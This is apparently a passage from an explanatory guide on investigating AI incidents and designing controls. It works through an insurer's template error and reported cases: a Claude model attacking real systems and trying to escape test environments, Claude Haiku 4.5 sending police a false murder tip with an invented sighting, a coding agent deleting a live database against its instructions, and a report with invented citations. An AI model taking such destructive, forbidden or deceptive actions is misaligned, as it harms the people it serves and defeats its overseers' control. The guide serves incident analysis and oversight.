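The insurer changed its template on 2 November and its provider changed the model on 5 November, so either could be to blame. The investigator compares the logged letters from before and after each change, using a sample of 400 for version 18:

| Template | Model version | Letters read | Wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14 September | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |
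| 19 | 14 September | 204 | 47 (23%) |
| 19 | 5 November | 408 | 98 (24%) |

The error rate jumped when the template changed and hardly moved when the model changed. This suggests that the template caused the increase, but something else could also have started on 2 November, such as a new form on which handlers enter their reasons for refusal.

To rule that out, the investigator takes the stored prompts of 50 wrong letters and runs each one twice on the current model, once with version 19 of the template and once with version 18, changing nothing else. The deadline is wrong in 30 of the 50 new letters with version 19 and in none with version 18. The template is therefore the cause, even though the error does not recur every time.

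The rerun is also the first evidence that version 18 works with the new model. But finding no failures in 50 letters is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, so the insurer should run its usual test of 200 letters before it restores the old template.

Anthropic used a similar method on the cybersecurity incidents. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation, which might have explained why it attacked real systems. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, but Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The false instruction therefore did not fully explain its behaviour, at least in that case.

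### Correcting, notifying and changing the control

The insurer writes to all 150 customers, explains that the earlier letter gave the wrong deadline, and allows 90 days from the date of the new letter. The earliest false deadline was 2 December, so a correction posted in mid-November should arrive before anyone gives up on an appeal because of the wrong date. If the insurer had found the error in January, it would also have needed to invite late appeals from customers who had believed the first letter.

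Whether the insurer must tell a regulator depends on the error and the country. If a faulty template had sent customers' details to the wrong people, for example, the insurer would generally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to report it to the data protection authority under the GDPR.

Finally, the insurer adds a software check that compares the appeals deadline in each refusal with the one in the policy. It tests the check on some of the 150 wrong letters and adds a few of them to the next seeded-error test.

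A new control can be too closely fitted to the last incident. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than reading transcripts afterwards. But it may not help when a model misuses internet access that it is supposed to have, as happened in another Anthropic test.

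### A false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

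The model's instructions were the first control to fail. They prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action the company found.

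The second failure was that nobody read the log. Anthropic had a transcript of the test, and the police website had stored the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" tests like this one until last. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it on 7 October, nine days later.

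Reading transcripts from the riskiest tests first is sensible, but a test in which a model can send forms to any website is not obviously low-risk. A program that searched all the transcripts for forms sent to government sites would probably have found the tip much sooner. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. If somebody had read the tip transcript in July, Anthropic might have blocked form submissions before August.

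Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Waiting can prevent a false alarm and allow a fuller, more useful report, but on 28 September Anthropic was already sure enough to shut down the testing process. It could have told the police that day which form the model had filled in and that the text was false, then sent the technical findings later.

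Bot Mutiny points out that news reports date the notice to 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. A deployer can avoid such disagreements by logging the time, recipient and text of each notification as a decision record.

The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new tools blocked all the described cases in testing. A repaired control should pass that test, but passing does not show how well the tools would handle kinds of error Anthropic has not yet seen.

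### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test copy of the system when it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them.

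Only the instruction protected the live data from the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes three other weaknesses: the agent's access token had broad permissions, Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

Engineers could use a log of these events to work out which permissions to remove, but the log could not have prevented the loss of the database, because nobody can read an alert and respond within nine seconds. A token that worked only in the test system would have prevented the deletion, and a delay before deletions became final would have made it easy to reverse.

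The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway first indicated it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

### Why an agent's confession is not evidence

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, subtitled "It Confessed in Writing", PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane published the agent's explanation of what it had done. A techyes news note, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026), advises caution about some details because they came from the chatbot itself.

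When somebody asks a language model why it did something, it writes a new piece of text based on the conversation so far. Like the reasoning a model writes before it answers, that text can be plausible and wrong. The wording of the question can also encourage a confession ("Why did you break the rules?") or an excuse ("Were the instructions unclear?"). In a long task, the software may also have cut the relevant steps from the text that the model receives.

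An investigator should therefore check each statement against a log from the system that the agent acted on:

| Statement an agent might make | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| "I deleted one volume." | The cloud provider's log of deletions |
| "I used a token from an unrelated file." | The trace log's list of opened files, and the provider's record of the token used |
| "I did not look at what the volume contained." | The provider's log of read requests |
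| "I assumed the volume belonged to the test system." | No log can confirm this |

The statement about an assumption is a possible explanation. The investigator can test it by rerunning the task in a safe environment with the volume clearly labelled as live. An agent's account can still save time by showing where to look.

The same caution applies to a company's account of its model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but that this view might change with further analysis. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their own records, so its existence is much more certain than Anthropic's explanation of it. Those records also showed that the tip had gone no further, which Anthropic could not have learned from its transcript.

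### Invented references in a government report

Deloitte's Australian firm received A$440,000 for a report that the country's employment department published in July 2025. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

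Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the false references. One credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, so he immediately suspected it was invented. Review before publication, the control that failed, should have included looking up each reference.

Software could do much of that work by searching library catalogues and court databases for every work cited. It would catch references to sources that do not exist, but it would miss real sources that do not support the claim, like the clause cited in the burst pipe letter.

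### What incident cases can and cannot show

| Case | Control that failed | How the error came to light | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Instructions to the model, and reading of test logs | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | 72 days |
| January break-in during a cybersecurity test | Isolation from the internet, and the first search of transcripts | Staff gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |
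| PocketOS | Limits on access, and separate backups | The database was gone | Within a day |
| Deloitte report | Review before publication | An outside researcher | Less than three months |

People noticed the deleted database quickly because a business stopped working. The other errors interrupted nobody's work and lasted for weeks or months. A deployer that relies on noticing incidents as they happen will therefore tend to miss false statements in documents that look normal.

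Cases like these show how a control can fail, and one is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They cannot show how often controls fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Public cases also leave out all the errors that nobody noticed and most of those that a reviewer stopped.

Complaints alone can be misleading. In a normal month, the insurer's handlers stop 80 wrong letters, but they approved every letter behind the six or so complaints, so someone who studied only the complaints would conclude that review never works.

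Public incident databases have the same limitation, and their entries can also go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", although Railway later restored the data.

Even when the total is known, the incident rate may not be useful. Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, but many of those tasks may have had no internet access. Its first search found three incidents in about 141,000 tests where access seemed possible, or about one in 47,000. Those were cybersecurity tests run without the safeguards of the released models, so that rate is little help in estimating the risk from an assistant that drafts letters.

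A deployer can get better figures from its incident register if the register includes errors that staff caught in time. An insurer, for example, could record the type of each error, how long it lasted and who found it. If customers find most of the wrong deadlines while handlers find most of the wrong amounts, the insurer knows to improve its deadline check first.
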